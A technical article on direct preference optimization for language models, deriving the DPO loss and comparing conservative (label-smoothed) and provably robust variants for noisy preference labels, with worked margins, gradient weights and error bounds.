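# Robust and conservative losses for direct preference optimization

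## How direct preference optimization overfits single comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons in which a person or another model has picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model by trial and error to produce answers that score highly. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss function that ordinary gradient descent can minimize. DPO spread quickly. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF and post-training, credits Zephyr-Beta, Tülu 2 and other models of fall 2023 with opening up research on it, and Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through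 Reward Model Distillation*, count Llama 3 among the larger projects that adopted it.

A well-known weakness of direct preference optimization (DPO) is that its loss keeps falling as the model separates the chosen answer in a pair further from the rejected one, however large the separation already is and even if the label is wrong. Researchers have since proposed modified losses that change how training treats each comparison. Some assume that a share of the labels is reversed. Others set a finite target for the separation, minimize the loss under an unfavourable version of the data, or reduce the influence of pairs that look mislabelled.

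### From comparisons to the loss

A comparison consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. To connect such labels with quality, DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

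The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward between two answers into the probability p that the better one is chosen. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, the reward difference equals the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1 − p)).

The model can represent only some preferences. If answer A beats B with log-odds 1 and B beats C with log-odds 1, the model requires A to beat C with log-odds 2. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that preferences fit the model if and only if their log-odds sum to zero around every such triangle of answers (A over B, B over C, C over A). Cyclic preferences violate this condition, but preferences with a consistent ranking can violate it too, and using a larger network does not fix the misfit.

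RLHF looks for the policy π (the language model, viewed as a probability distribution over answers) that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The expectation is over prompts and the answers π produces. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over those answers and measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the answers.

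This problem has an exact solution. Moving the KL term inside the expectation and dividing by −β turns it into the minimization of the average of

log [ π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)) ].

The denominator is the reference policy with each answer reweighted by its reward. It does not sum to 1 over all answers, but dividing it by its sum, Z(x), makes it a proper distribution. The objective is then the KL divergence between π and that distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

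π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Computing Z(x) requires summing over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving for the reward: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels, leaving only probabilities that the two models can compute.

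The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) is the implicit reward of an answer. The margin z of a comparison is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one:

z = β [ log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ].

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss for one comparison,

ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)),

which training averages over the dataset. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is 0 and every loss is log 2, about 0.69.

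The slope of this loss with respect to z is −σ(−z). Its magnitude, σ(−z), is the gradient weight, which determines how strongly a comparison pushes up its own margin. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one in proportion to β · σ(−z). The weight starts at 0.5, then approaches 1 as the model disagrees more strongly with the label and 0 as it agrees more strongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. But the weight depends only on z, so a comparison at z = −3 gets a weight of 0.95 whether the model misjudged the answers or the labeller clicked on the wrong one.

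The loss under the opposite label has a simple form. Reversing a label swaps the two answers and turns z into −z. Taking e^z out of the logarithm gives

ℓ(−z) = log(1 + e^z) = log(e^z (1 + e^(−z))) = ℓ(z) + z.

The loss on the reversed label, ℓ(−z), equals the loss on the recorded label, ℓ(z), plus the margin z. A loss that puts weight a on the recorded label and weight b on its reverse is therefore (a + b) ℓ(z) + b z, or DPO's loss rescaled plus a linear term. Several of the robust losses have this form and differ in the slope of the linear term.

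### One label sets no limit on the margin

Suppose that a fraction p of labellers would choose y⁺ over y⁻. Averaged over labellers, the loss is p ℓ(z) + (1 − p) ℓ(−z), which the identity reduces to ℓ(z) + (1 − p) z. Its slope is σ(z) − p, so the minimum lies where σ(z) = p, at

z = log(p/(1 − p)).

Wills and colleagues state that the logistic loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the true preference. This margin is log 4, about 1.39, when the preference probability p is 0.8, and it is infinite when the preference is certain.

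The optimum is finite because of the term (1 − p) z, which comes from labellers who disagree. Preference datasets seldom record this disagreement. Fisch and colleagues note that one can usually expect one annotation per pair, or a few at most. With one annotation, the observed fraction is always 1, so the linear term disappears and leaves only ℓ(z), which keeps falling as z grows. Even with three labels per pair, all three agree 52% of the time at p = 0.8, and those pairs again have no finite best margin.

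Fisch and colleagues proved a version of this for whole datasets. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. Under these assumptions, for any positive β, every global minimizer of the DPO loss sends the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's to infinity, relative to the same ratio under the reference policy. The assumptions are crude, but Fisch and colleagues argue that a network with billions of parameters, trained on far fewer comparisons with hardly any repeated labels, is closer to this case than it first appears.

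The margin for a pair is β times the change in the log of π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x), so a margin of z means that this ratio has grown by a factor of e^(z/β). With β = 0.1, the factor is e^(10z).

| Margin z | Implied preference σ(z) | Growth of the probability ratio | Loss ℓ(z) | Gradient weight σ(−z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
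| 10 | 99.995% | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

With β = 0.1, if two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, a margin of 2 makes the chosen one about 490 million (e^20) times as likely as the other. Small changes per token can produce this large ratio, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Spread evenly over two answers of 100 tokens each, a margin of 2 makes each chosen token about 10% more likely and each rejected token about 10% less likely. At a margin of 10, the increase is 65% and the decrease is 39%. A large ratio is not a fault in itself, since the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem also multiplies the ratio by e^20 when the true rewards differ by 2.

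Raising the margin from z = 5 to z = 10 lowers the loss on the recorded label by 0.0067 and raises the loss on the opposite label by almost 5. The increase therefore lowers the average loss over labellers only if fewer than about one in 750 would choose the other answer. One label cannot establish that, yet the increase always lowers the DPO loss, which is computed only on the recorded label.

### Why β does not hold the policy back

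The KL penalty was supposed to prevent this kind of drift. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed why it fails when preferences are certain. Suppose that every labeller prefers y to y′. The Bradley–Terry model can produce a probability of 1 only if the reward difference is infinite. Under the exact solution above,

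π*(y′|x)/π*(y|x) = (π₀(y′|x)/π₀(y|x)) · e^(−(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))/β).

An infinite difference divided by any finite β is still infinite, so the ratio is zero and the policy never produces y′.

This happens because the reward has no upper limit, while the penalty does. If these are the only two answers and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, a policy that always produces y has a KL divergence of log 2, the maximum possible. The penalty therefore never exceeds about 0.69β, and a large enough reward difference will outweigh it. The penalty restrains the policy less well before preferences reach certainty, because the reward is the log-odds of the preference. Raising a preference from 50% to 73% adds one unit of reward, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%.

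Few real preferences are certain, but a small sample can make them look certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in which the true probability that one answer is preferred to the other is 0.8, but the few available labels all agree. The fitted preference is then 1, and the fitted policy gives the losing answer a probability of zero. They tested this with three possible answers, no prompt, and three comparisons in which the first answer beat the other two and the second beat the third. Over 18,000 training steps, repeated with ten random seeds, DPO converged to always producing the first answer at every penalty strength they tried. To fix this, they proposed a squared loss that gives the margin a finite target.

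In theory, the same argument applies to RLHF, which also uses the Bradley–Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids the problem in practice because its reward model underfits. Developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty can counterbalance them. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Fisch and colleagues write that β can slow the policy's approach to the degenerate solution but cannot prevent the policy from heading there. β still matters in practice because every actual training run stops before reaching that solution. At a given margin, β also determines how far the policy has moved: a margin of 5 multiplies the probability ratio by 5.2 × 10²¹ when β = 0.1 but only by 148 when β = 1.

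Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, are less critical of the logistic loss. They show that any smooth loss of this type behaves like a squared loss close to the reference policy. For DPO the approximation is ℓ(z) ≈ log 2 − z/2 + z²/8, and the quadratic term pulls the policy back towards the reference. The approximation has its minimum at z = 2, but the true loss keeps falling and flattens out. The pull towards the reference therefore weakens as the margin grows, although the pressure to increase the margin weakens too. They conclude that losses like DPO's are reasonably well behaved in practice, since people almost never agree completely.

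That conclusion is too optimistic for a dataset with one label per pair, where each preference is recorded as certain even though the people were not. It holds up better when a network shares its parameters across many similar comparisons, because two near-identical pairs with opposite labels restrain each other and together restore the missing (1 − p) z term. Training length also limits the margin. If small gradient steps could move the margin of one pair freely, reaching z = 5 would take about 18 times as many steps as reaching z = 2, and reaching z = 10 about 145 times as many as reaching z = 5. For this reason, Im and Li analyse training over a finite number of steps rather than at convergence in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* The infinite margin is best read as the direction in which DPO moves a pair. How far the pair moves depends on the length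 of training, the capacity of the model and how much the comparisons overlap.

### Three faults under one name

Writers on DPO use "overfitting" for at least three faults, and a loss that cures one of them may do nothing for another.

DPO can overfit by learning a reversed label, where a labeller misread the answers or a judging model made an error, and the worse answer was recorded as chosen. The margin should then be negative, but DPO pushes it up, and pushes hardest where the model had the order right. Such labels are common. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the standard model, in which each label flips at random with a fixed probability below one half. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which smooths the labels, and provably robust DPO (rDPO), which corrects the loss for flips, both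 assume this model. Losses that give suspect comparisons less weight are also meant to address reversed labels. However, a label against the majority is not necessarily an error. At p = 0.8, one honest labeller in five picks the less popular answer, and a single label per pair is not enough to distinguish that disagreement from a flip.

Direct preference optimization can also overfit a correctly labeled comparison by widening its margin too far. For example, the evidence might support a margin of about 1.4, but training raises it to 5. Detecting bad labels would not help, because the label is correct. The hinge loss and the squared loss address this by removing the incentive to widen a margin beyond a set point. Label smoothing also helps, because giving any weight to the opposite label restores the linear term that makes the best margin finite.

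The remaining fault is overoptimization, in which the true quality of the model's answers stalls or falls while the training objective still improves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires true reward to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the first careful measurement of overoptimization in reward-model training. A fixed "gold" model stood in for people and labelled every pair by its own score, and the gold score still rose and then fell as optimization continued. Those labels contained no reversals, so overoptimization does not require label noise. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall in DPO.

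The margin between two recorded answers can look healthy while the model overfits, because it doesn't measure the probability of other answers the model can produce. Wills and colleagues point out that both answers in a pair can become less likely even as the preferred one becomes more likely relative to the other. In the setting that Fisch and colleagues analyse, the minimizers of the DPO loss include policies that place nearly all their probability on answers not in the training data. The KL penalty in the original objective would increase with such a shift because it averages over answers the policy produces, whereas the restraint that Tang and colleagues identify in the DPO loss acts only on answers in the dataset.

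Losses that correct or discount labels, or that cap the margin, were not designed to address overoptimization. Methods that do address it tend to start from coverage, meaning how well the answers in the data represent those the trained model may produce. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, for instance, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies on separate parts of the data and favour the answers on which the policies agree. Worst-case losses fall between these two groups. They minimize the worst loss over a range of data distributions near the training set, which can include one with different labels or a different mix of prompts, but a distribution of comparisons gives no direct information about an answer that no one has compared.

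## Conservative DPO: smoothing the labels

DPO trains the model to predict each recorded preference with probability 1, so a single label sets no limit on the margin. Conservative DPO (cDPO) lowers this target to 1 − ε for every label, where ε is an assumed flip rate between 0 and one half. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's creators, proposed cDPO in 2023 in *A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO*, and Chowdhury and colleagues credit Mitchell with the name.

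The loss mixes the DPO loss on the recorded label with the DPO loss on its reverse:

(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + εz.

The right-hand side follows from the identity ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, so cDPO is DPO plus a penalty of ε times the margin. With ε = 0.2, the loss equals the average DPO loss when five people label the pair and one disagrees with the other four.

The change takes one line of code. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training library, lists ε as an option called label_smoothing, with a default of 0, which gives ordinary DPO. PyTorch's torchtune library computes the same mixture.

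### A finite stopping point

The gradient weight of the smoothed loss is σ(−z) − ε, which is DPO's weight minus a constant. It reaches zero when σ(z) = 1 − ε, at

z* = log((1 − ε)/ε).

The loss is convex, so this is its only minimum. Training on a pair raises its margin if it is below z* and lowers it if it is above. With ε = 0.1, a pair at z = 5 has a weight of 0.007 under DPO and −0.093 under cDPO.

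| Assumed flip rate ε | Best margin z* | z*/β at β = 0.1 | Growth of the probability ratio at z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 29.4 | 6.1 × 10¹² |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 58 |

The third column is the change from the reference policy in the log ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) accordingly describes cDPO as optimizing to a fixed delta from the reference model. The flip rate ε sets the target strength of preference, and β converts that strength into a distance.

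A finite target also makes the KL penalty effective again. *C2-DPO* (2025) treats DPO and related methods as classifiers and shows that soft labels are enough to restore the penalty's effect, without switching from the logistic loss to the squared loss of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues.

cDPO does much less about reversed labels. If the model has the order right and the label is wrong, so that z = −3, cDPO with ε = 0.1 lowers the pair's weight only from 0.95 to 0.85. The wrong label still pushes harder than almost any correct one. What smoothing changes is the end point, since the pair now stops at a wrong margin of 2.2 instead of continuing upwards.

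### Smoothing as added noise

Label smoothing comes from classification. A classifier normally learns to give the correct class a probability of 1, and smoothing moves a small part of that probability to the other classes. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) cites uses of it going back to Szegedy and colleagues in 2016. cDPO applies label smoothing to two classes, the recorded preference and its reverse.

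It is an odd remedy for wrong labels. Lukasik and colleagues point out in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (2020) that smoothing is equivalent to injecting symmetric noise into the labels, although they found it competitive with methods that correct the loss for noise. The same equivalence holds for cDPO. If a fraction q of the recorded labels on a pair favours y⁺, the average cDPO loss is lowest at

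σ(z) = (1 − 2ε) q + ε,

which is the fraction that would favour y⁺ if someone flipped each label once more with probability ε.

Suppose that 80% of people prefer y⁺ and that 10% of labels then flip at random. The share of labels favoring y⁺ falls to 74%, and cDPO with ε = 0.1 lowers the model's prediction further, to 69%. The margins are 1.39 for the true preference, 1.05 for DPO trained on many such labels, and 0.81 for cDPO. Smoothing moves the model further from the true preference even though ε matches the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues consider this bias a drawback of cDPO and built rDPO to remove it.

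The bias still leaves y⁺ ahead, because the formula maps any share above one half to another share above one half. In exchange, the model depends less on which label a pair happened to receive. Huang and colleagues analyse this trade-off for the gradient of one pair. Without smoothing, the gradient from one label is correct on average but varies with the labeller. At ε = 0.5, both possible labels give the same gradient, so the variance is zero but the label has no effect. Smoothing can therefore improve a model trained on one label per pair, even though it is the wrong correction for a dataset with many labels per pair.

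### The exact likelihood under random flips

cDPO is often presented as the loss for data with random flips, but maximum likelihood leads to a different one. Suppose that a clean label follows the Bradley–Terry model and then flips with probability ε. The dataset can record y⁺ as the winner because the clean label favoured it and survived, or because the clean label favoured y⁻ and flipped. The two cases add up to

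P(recorded label) = (1 − ε) σ(z) + ε σ(−z) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(z),

and the exact loss is minus the log of this probability. Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO from it with Jensen's inequality. Because −log is a convex function, −log of an average is never larger than the average of the −logs:

−log[(1 − ε) σ(z) + ε σ(−z)] ≤ (1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z).

The right-hand side is the cDPO loss, so cDPO minimizes an upper bound on the exact loss. The two are equal only at z = 0. With ε = 0.1, the exact loss is 0.11 at z = 5 and the bound is 0.51. At z = −5 they are 2.25 and 4.51. A bound this loose need not have its minimum in the same place, and here it does not. The gradient weight of the exact loss is

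(1 − 2ε) σ(z) σ(−z) / [ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(z)],

a formula that Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give in an equivalent form. For ε = 0.1 the weights compare as follows.

| Margin z | DPO | cDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 0.050 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.262 |
| −1.1 | 0.750 | 0.650 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2.2 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.088 |
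| 5 | 0.007 | −0.093 | 0.006 |

At the start of training, cDPO and the exact loss give every pair the same weight, 0.5 − ε. They diverge as the margins move away from zero. When the model strongly contradicts a label, a flip becomes the most likely explanation, so the exact loss levels off at −log ε and the pair loses almost all influence. When the model strongly agrees with a label, the pair's weight under the exact loss shrinks but stays positive for any ε below one half, so the margin has no finite stopping point. cDPO does stop the margin at a finite value, but it leaves reversed labels nearly as influential as they are in standard DPO.

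The exact loss ignores flipped labels, but it also ignores correct labels on pairs that the model badly misjudges, because the two look the same. The method works only if the model learns the right order from the other comparisons before it memorizes the wrong labels.

With enough labels and the right ε, the exact loss recovers the true preferences. In the example above, setting ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(z) equal to the recorded 74% gives σ(z) = 80%. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that, given correct flip rates, the loss has the same minimizer on corrupted data as the ordinary loss has on clean data. Their method lets the flip rate differ from pair to pair and estimates it from the lengths of the answers, how improbable they are under the model, and the margin. If the estimate exceeds one half, training lowers the pair's margin. They describe the weight as rising with the model's confidence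 in the label, but in their formula it peaks, at σ(z) = 0.25 when ε = 0.1, and then falls. Their proof that the estimated flip rates converge assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences, which is what training is supposed to achieve.

The two losses have a close connection, which Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use to fit the exact likelihood. Their algorithm, expectation-maximization, alternates between two steps. It first computes the probability w that each label is correct, given the current model and the reliability of the annotator. It then trains on a cDPO loss with w in place of 1 − ε. For an annotator who is right with probability 1 − ε, Bayes' rule gives

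w = σ(z + log((1 − ε)/ε)) = σ(z + z*).

Under the exact likelihood, the target margin therefore rises with the current margin and always stays z* above it, so training never reaches the target. cDPO uses a fixed target instead.

If the algorithm recomputes w at every step and the annotator is right more than half the time, a low w does not turn the training direction towards the opposite answer, although Cao and colleagues write that it does. At z = −5 and ε = 0.1, w is 0.057, which is above the model's prediction of 0.007, so training still raises the pair's margin, but only weakly. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, adding the method to DPO and three related losses raised win rates by up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another model compares answers.

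### From one ε to graded labels

cDPO applies one ε to the whole dataset, which Xu and colleagues contrast with their own flip rate for each pair. With ε = 0.1, a pair on which 99% of people agree and a pair on which 55% agree both head for a margin of 2.2. The true log-odds are 4.6 and 0.2, so training stops the clear pair at less than half its proper margin and takes the doubtful one to eleven times its own.

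The obvious improvement is to give each pair its own soft label p̂, an estimate of the share of people who prefer y⁺. With p̂ in place of 1 − ε, the margin stops at log(p̂/(1 − p̂)), the value that the votes of a large panel of labellers would imply. But p̂ is hard to obtain. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists ways to get it from a language model acting as judge, by averaging repeated verdicts, asking for a numerical score, or reading off the probability the judge assigns to each verdict. Human votes and reward models can also supply it.

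Ratings such as "slightly better" or "much better" are a possible substitute. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested them on HelpSteer3, a dataset with several annotators per pair, by holding out one annotator at a time and checking whether the strength of the other ratings predicted that annotator's choice. The test found that strength carries relevant information, but it did not show that the steps of the scale are equal or that a rating corresponds to a known probability, so "much better" cannot simply be translated into p̂ = 0.95.

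Huang and colleagues work out how much to smooth a single label when the true preference is q. The amount that minimizes the expected squared error of the gradient is 2q(1 − q), which is also the chance that two random labellers disagree. It is 0.095 for a clear pair with q = 0.95 and 0.48 for a doubtful pair with q = 0.6. Since q is unknown, their method groups pairs by the model's predicted preference and uses the fraction of labels in each group that contradict the prediction as that group's ε. The resulting predictions are deliberately cautious. When the true preference is 80%, the ideal version of the method predicts 68%. Huang and colleagues report results competitive with DPO on models of 7 and 15 billion parameters. However, the method measures contradictions against the model's own training labels, so if the model has memorized wrong labels, it will find too few contradictions and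 smooth too little.

cDPO can predict preferences more accurately than DPO and still generate worse answers. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared DPO on binary labels with cDPO on soft labels, both taken from Google's PaLM 2-L model. On a dataset of everyday plans, cDPO was on average the best at predicting which of two answers the judge preferred, but its plans beat GPT-4's only 36% of the time, against 66% for DPO. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. It illustrates the mismatch with an example that has 100 possible actions and training data that peak at a poor one. cDPO learned the preferences accurately, but its policy's most likely action still had a low reward, while DPO moved probability to better actions.

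This result is a serious problem for cDPO, though a lower β would also have moved the policy further from the poor peak. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of accurate margins from the effect of how far the policy moved. PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the final answers, so answers that matched its preferences had an advantage.

The paper's alternative, geometric DPO, replaces z in the DPO loss with (2p̂ − 1)z. Its weight at z = 0 is p̂ − 0.5, the same as cDPO's, but it never turns negative for p̂ above one half. The two methods differ most on an even pair (p̂ = 0.5), where cDPO pulls the margin to zero and geometric DPO ignores the pair. Geometric DPO's plans beat GPT-4's 72% of the time. The method slows the growth of margins on doubtful pairs but sets no finite limit on them, so this result is not evidence that such limits help. *PLC-DPO* (2026) handles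 even pairs explicitly by assigning each comparison a probability of being clean, flipped or tied.

In other papers, the results depend on the kind of noise. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to label Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations. Against a model trained on the original labels, stronger smoothing raised the share of wins and ties from 37% to 67.2%. The model, Qwen3 0.6B, tended to produce degenerate output when DPO used the probe's labels, so some of the gain may come from preventing that. In the synthetic tests of *ADPO* (2025), hard labels did best in 7 of 12 scenarios, including two of the three with heavy random noise, and soft labels did better when the test data differed from the training data. A soft label helps only to the extent that its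 p̂ is informative, and heavy noise corrupts p̂ as well as the label.

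## Provably robust DPO: cancelling random flips

When labels flip at random, smoothing moves a model's predictions further from the true preferences. Provably robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, instead reweights the loss so that the errors from flipped labels cancel on average. With enough noisy comparisons, the model learns the preferences it would have learned from clean ones. The drawback is that rDPO pushes up the margin of a single comparison harder than DPO does.

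### Solving for the corrected loss

Suppose that every label flips with the same known probability ε, below one half. A pair with margin z under its clean label enters the dataset with margin z if the label survives and −z if it flips. The aim is a corrected loss, ℓ̂, whose average over these two cases equals the DPO loss on the clean label. The same must hold when the clean label points the other way, which gives two equations:

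(1 − ε) ℓ̂(z) + ε ℓ̂(−z) = ℓ(z)

(1 − ε) ℓ̂(−z) + ε ℓ̂(z) = ℓ(−z).

Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates ℓ̂(−z). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, what remains is the rDPO loss:

ℓ̂(z) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaging this loss over the flip confirms that the noise cancels:

(1 − ε) ℓ̂(z) + ε ℓ̂(−z)
= [(1 − ε)² ℓ(z) − ε(1 − ε) ℓ(−z) + ε(1 − ε) ℓ(−z) − ε² ℓ(z)] / (1 − 2ε)
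= ℓ(z).

With a flip rate of ε = 0.1, the rDPO loss is 1.125 ℓ(z) − 0.125 ℓ(−z). For a pair with a clean margin of 2, the DPO loss is 0.127. The rDPO loss is −0.123 if the label is correct and 2.377 if it is flipped. Its expected value is 0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127, the same as the DPO loss on the clean label.

The proof doesn't use the logistic form of ℓ, so the same method works for other losses. Natarajan, one of the three authors, had applied it to classification with noisy labels in 2013. Chowdhury and colleagues also give versions for the hinge loss, the squared loss, rankings of several answers and the reward model in RLHF.

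rDPO and cDPO both mix the losses on the two possible labels, but with opposite signs. At ε = 0.1, cDPO gives the recorded label a weight of 0.9 and its reverse 0.1, whereas rDPO gives them 1.125 and −0.125. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, call the second kind of mixture negative label smoothing and show that several established corrections for noisy labels amount to it.

### An example with many labels

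Suppose that 90% of people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ and that 10% of labels flip. The proportion of recorded labels favouring y⁺ is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With very many labels for this pair, DPO fits 0.82, while cDPO with ε = 0.1 fits 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.1 = 0.756.

For rDPO, let q be the share of recorded labels that favour y⁺. The identity ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z reduces the average loss to

q ℓ̂(z) + (1 − q) ℓ̂(−z) = ℓ(z) + (1 − q̂) z, where q̂ = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

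This is the average DPO loss for a population in which a share q̂ prefers y⁺. With q = 0.82, q̂ is 0.72/0.8 = 0.9, which is the true preference.

| Method | Fitted preference | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| True preference | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| DPO | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.756 | 1.13 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 |

Smoothing randomly flipped labels does worse than no correction, but smoothing can help a model trained on clean labels. Wei and colleagues work out how the two effects combine. If the best weight for the opposite label is s on clean data, it is (s − e)/(1 − 2e) on data with flip rate e. With s = 0, this is the rDPO correction. With s = e, the weight is zero and ordinary DPO is best, because the flips already provide the right amount of smoothing. In their tests on small classification datasets, positive smoothing did best at low noise rates, and negative smoothing became more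 competitive as noise increased.

### The error bound and its cost in data

No dataset has unlimited labels, so Chowdhury and colleagues also bound the error that remains after training on n comparisons. Their main result covers log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of d fixed features, up to a normalizing constant. A language model has this form if training changes only its last layer. The bound on the distance between the learned weights and the optimal ones is of order

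1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n),

with further factors that depend on β and on how large the margins can become. They describe it as the first such guarantee for a practical preference-optimization method, and setting ε = 0 gives a bound for DPO itself.

The theorem assumes that clean preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that labels flip independently at a known rate, and that both the features and the weights are bounded. The reference policy must also generate answers that vary in every feature, since the weight of a feature can't be learned from comparisons if the answers never differ on it. Under this last condition, multiplying a bound on the error in the learned weights by √κ gives a bound on lost reward, where κ compares how much the features vary under the trained policy with how much they vary under the reference policy.

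The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) appears because, in the proof, flips multiply the curvature of the unnormalized loss around the optimum by 1 − 2ε, while the bound on the noise in each comparison's gradient stays the same. With less curvature, the same amount of noise moves the solution further from the optimum. Because the error shrinks as 1/√n, keeping it constant takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons.

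| Flip rate ε | Weight on recorded label | Weight on reversed label | Comparisons needed relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.333 | −0.333 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 25 times |

The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) reflects information that the flips destroy, so a better loss of the same kind would not remove it. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, obtain the same factor in their error bound and describe it as optimal. They point out that random flips at a known rate are essentially the same as randomized response, a survey technique from 1965 in which each respondent gives the false answer with a fixed probability, which makes any individual answer deniable. Randomized response is one of the few settings in which the flip rate is known, because the survey's designer chose it.

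Zhou and colleagues view the rest of the theorem less favorably, crediting rDPO with an error that shrinks only as n^(−1/4), even for log-linear policies. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much. The two accounts differ because Chowdhury and colleagues drop the n^(−1/4) term from their general bound when the sampled answers cover every feature direction. In both papers, the bound for neural networks whose features change during training does not shrink to zero, however large n becomes. The theorem therefore supports rDPO in a simplified model of fine-tuning, but not in full training of a language model.

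### What the correction does to one pair

For one recorded label, the identity ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z reduces the rDPO loss to

ℓ̂(z) = ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

cDPO adds a penalty on the margin, εz, while rDPO subtracts a multiple of the margin and so rewards it. As z grows, ℓ(z) approaches zero and the linear term keeps falling, so the loss has no lower bound. With ε = 0.1, raising the margin from 5 to 10 lowers the DPO loss by 0.0067 and the rDPO loss by 0.63.

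The gradient weight is

σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε),

which is DPO's weight plus a constant. It never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4.

| Margin z | DPO | cDPO, ε = 0.1 | rDPO, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.853 | 1.078 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 2.2 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.093 | 0.132 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | −0.100 | 0.125 |

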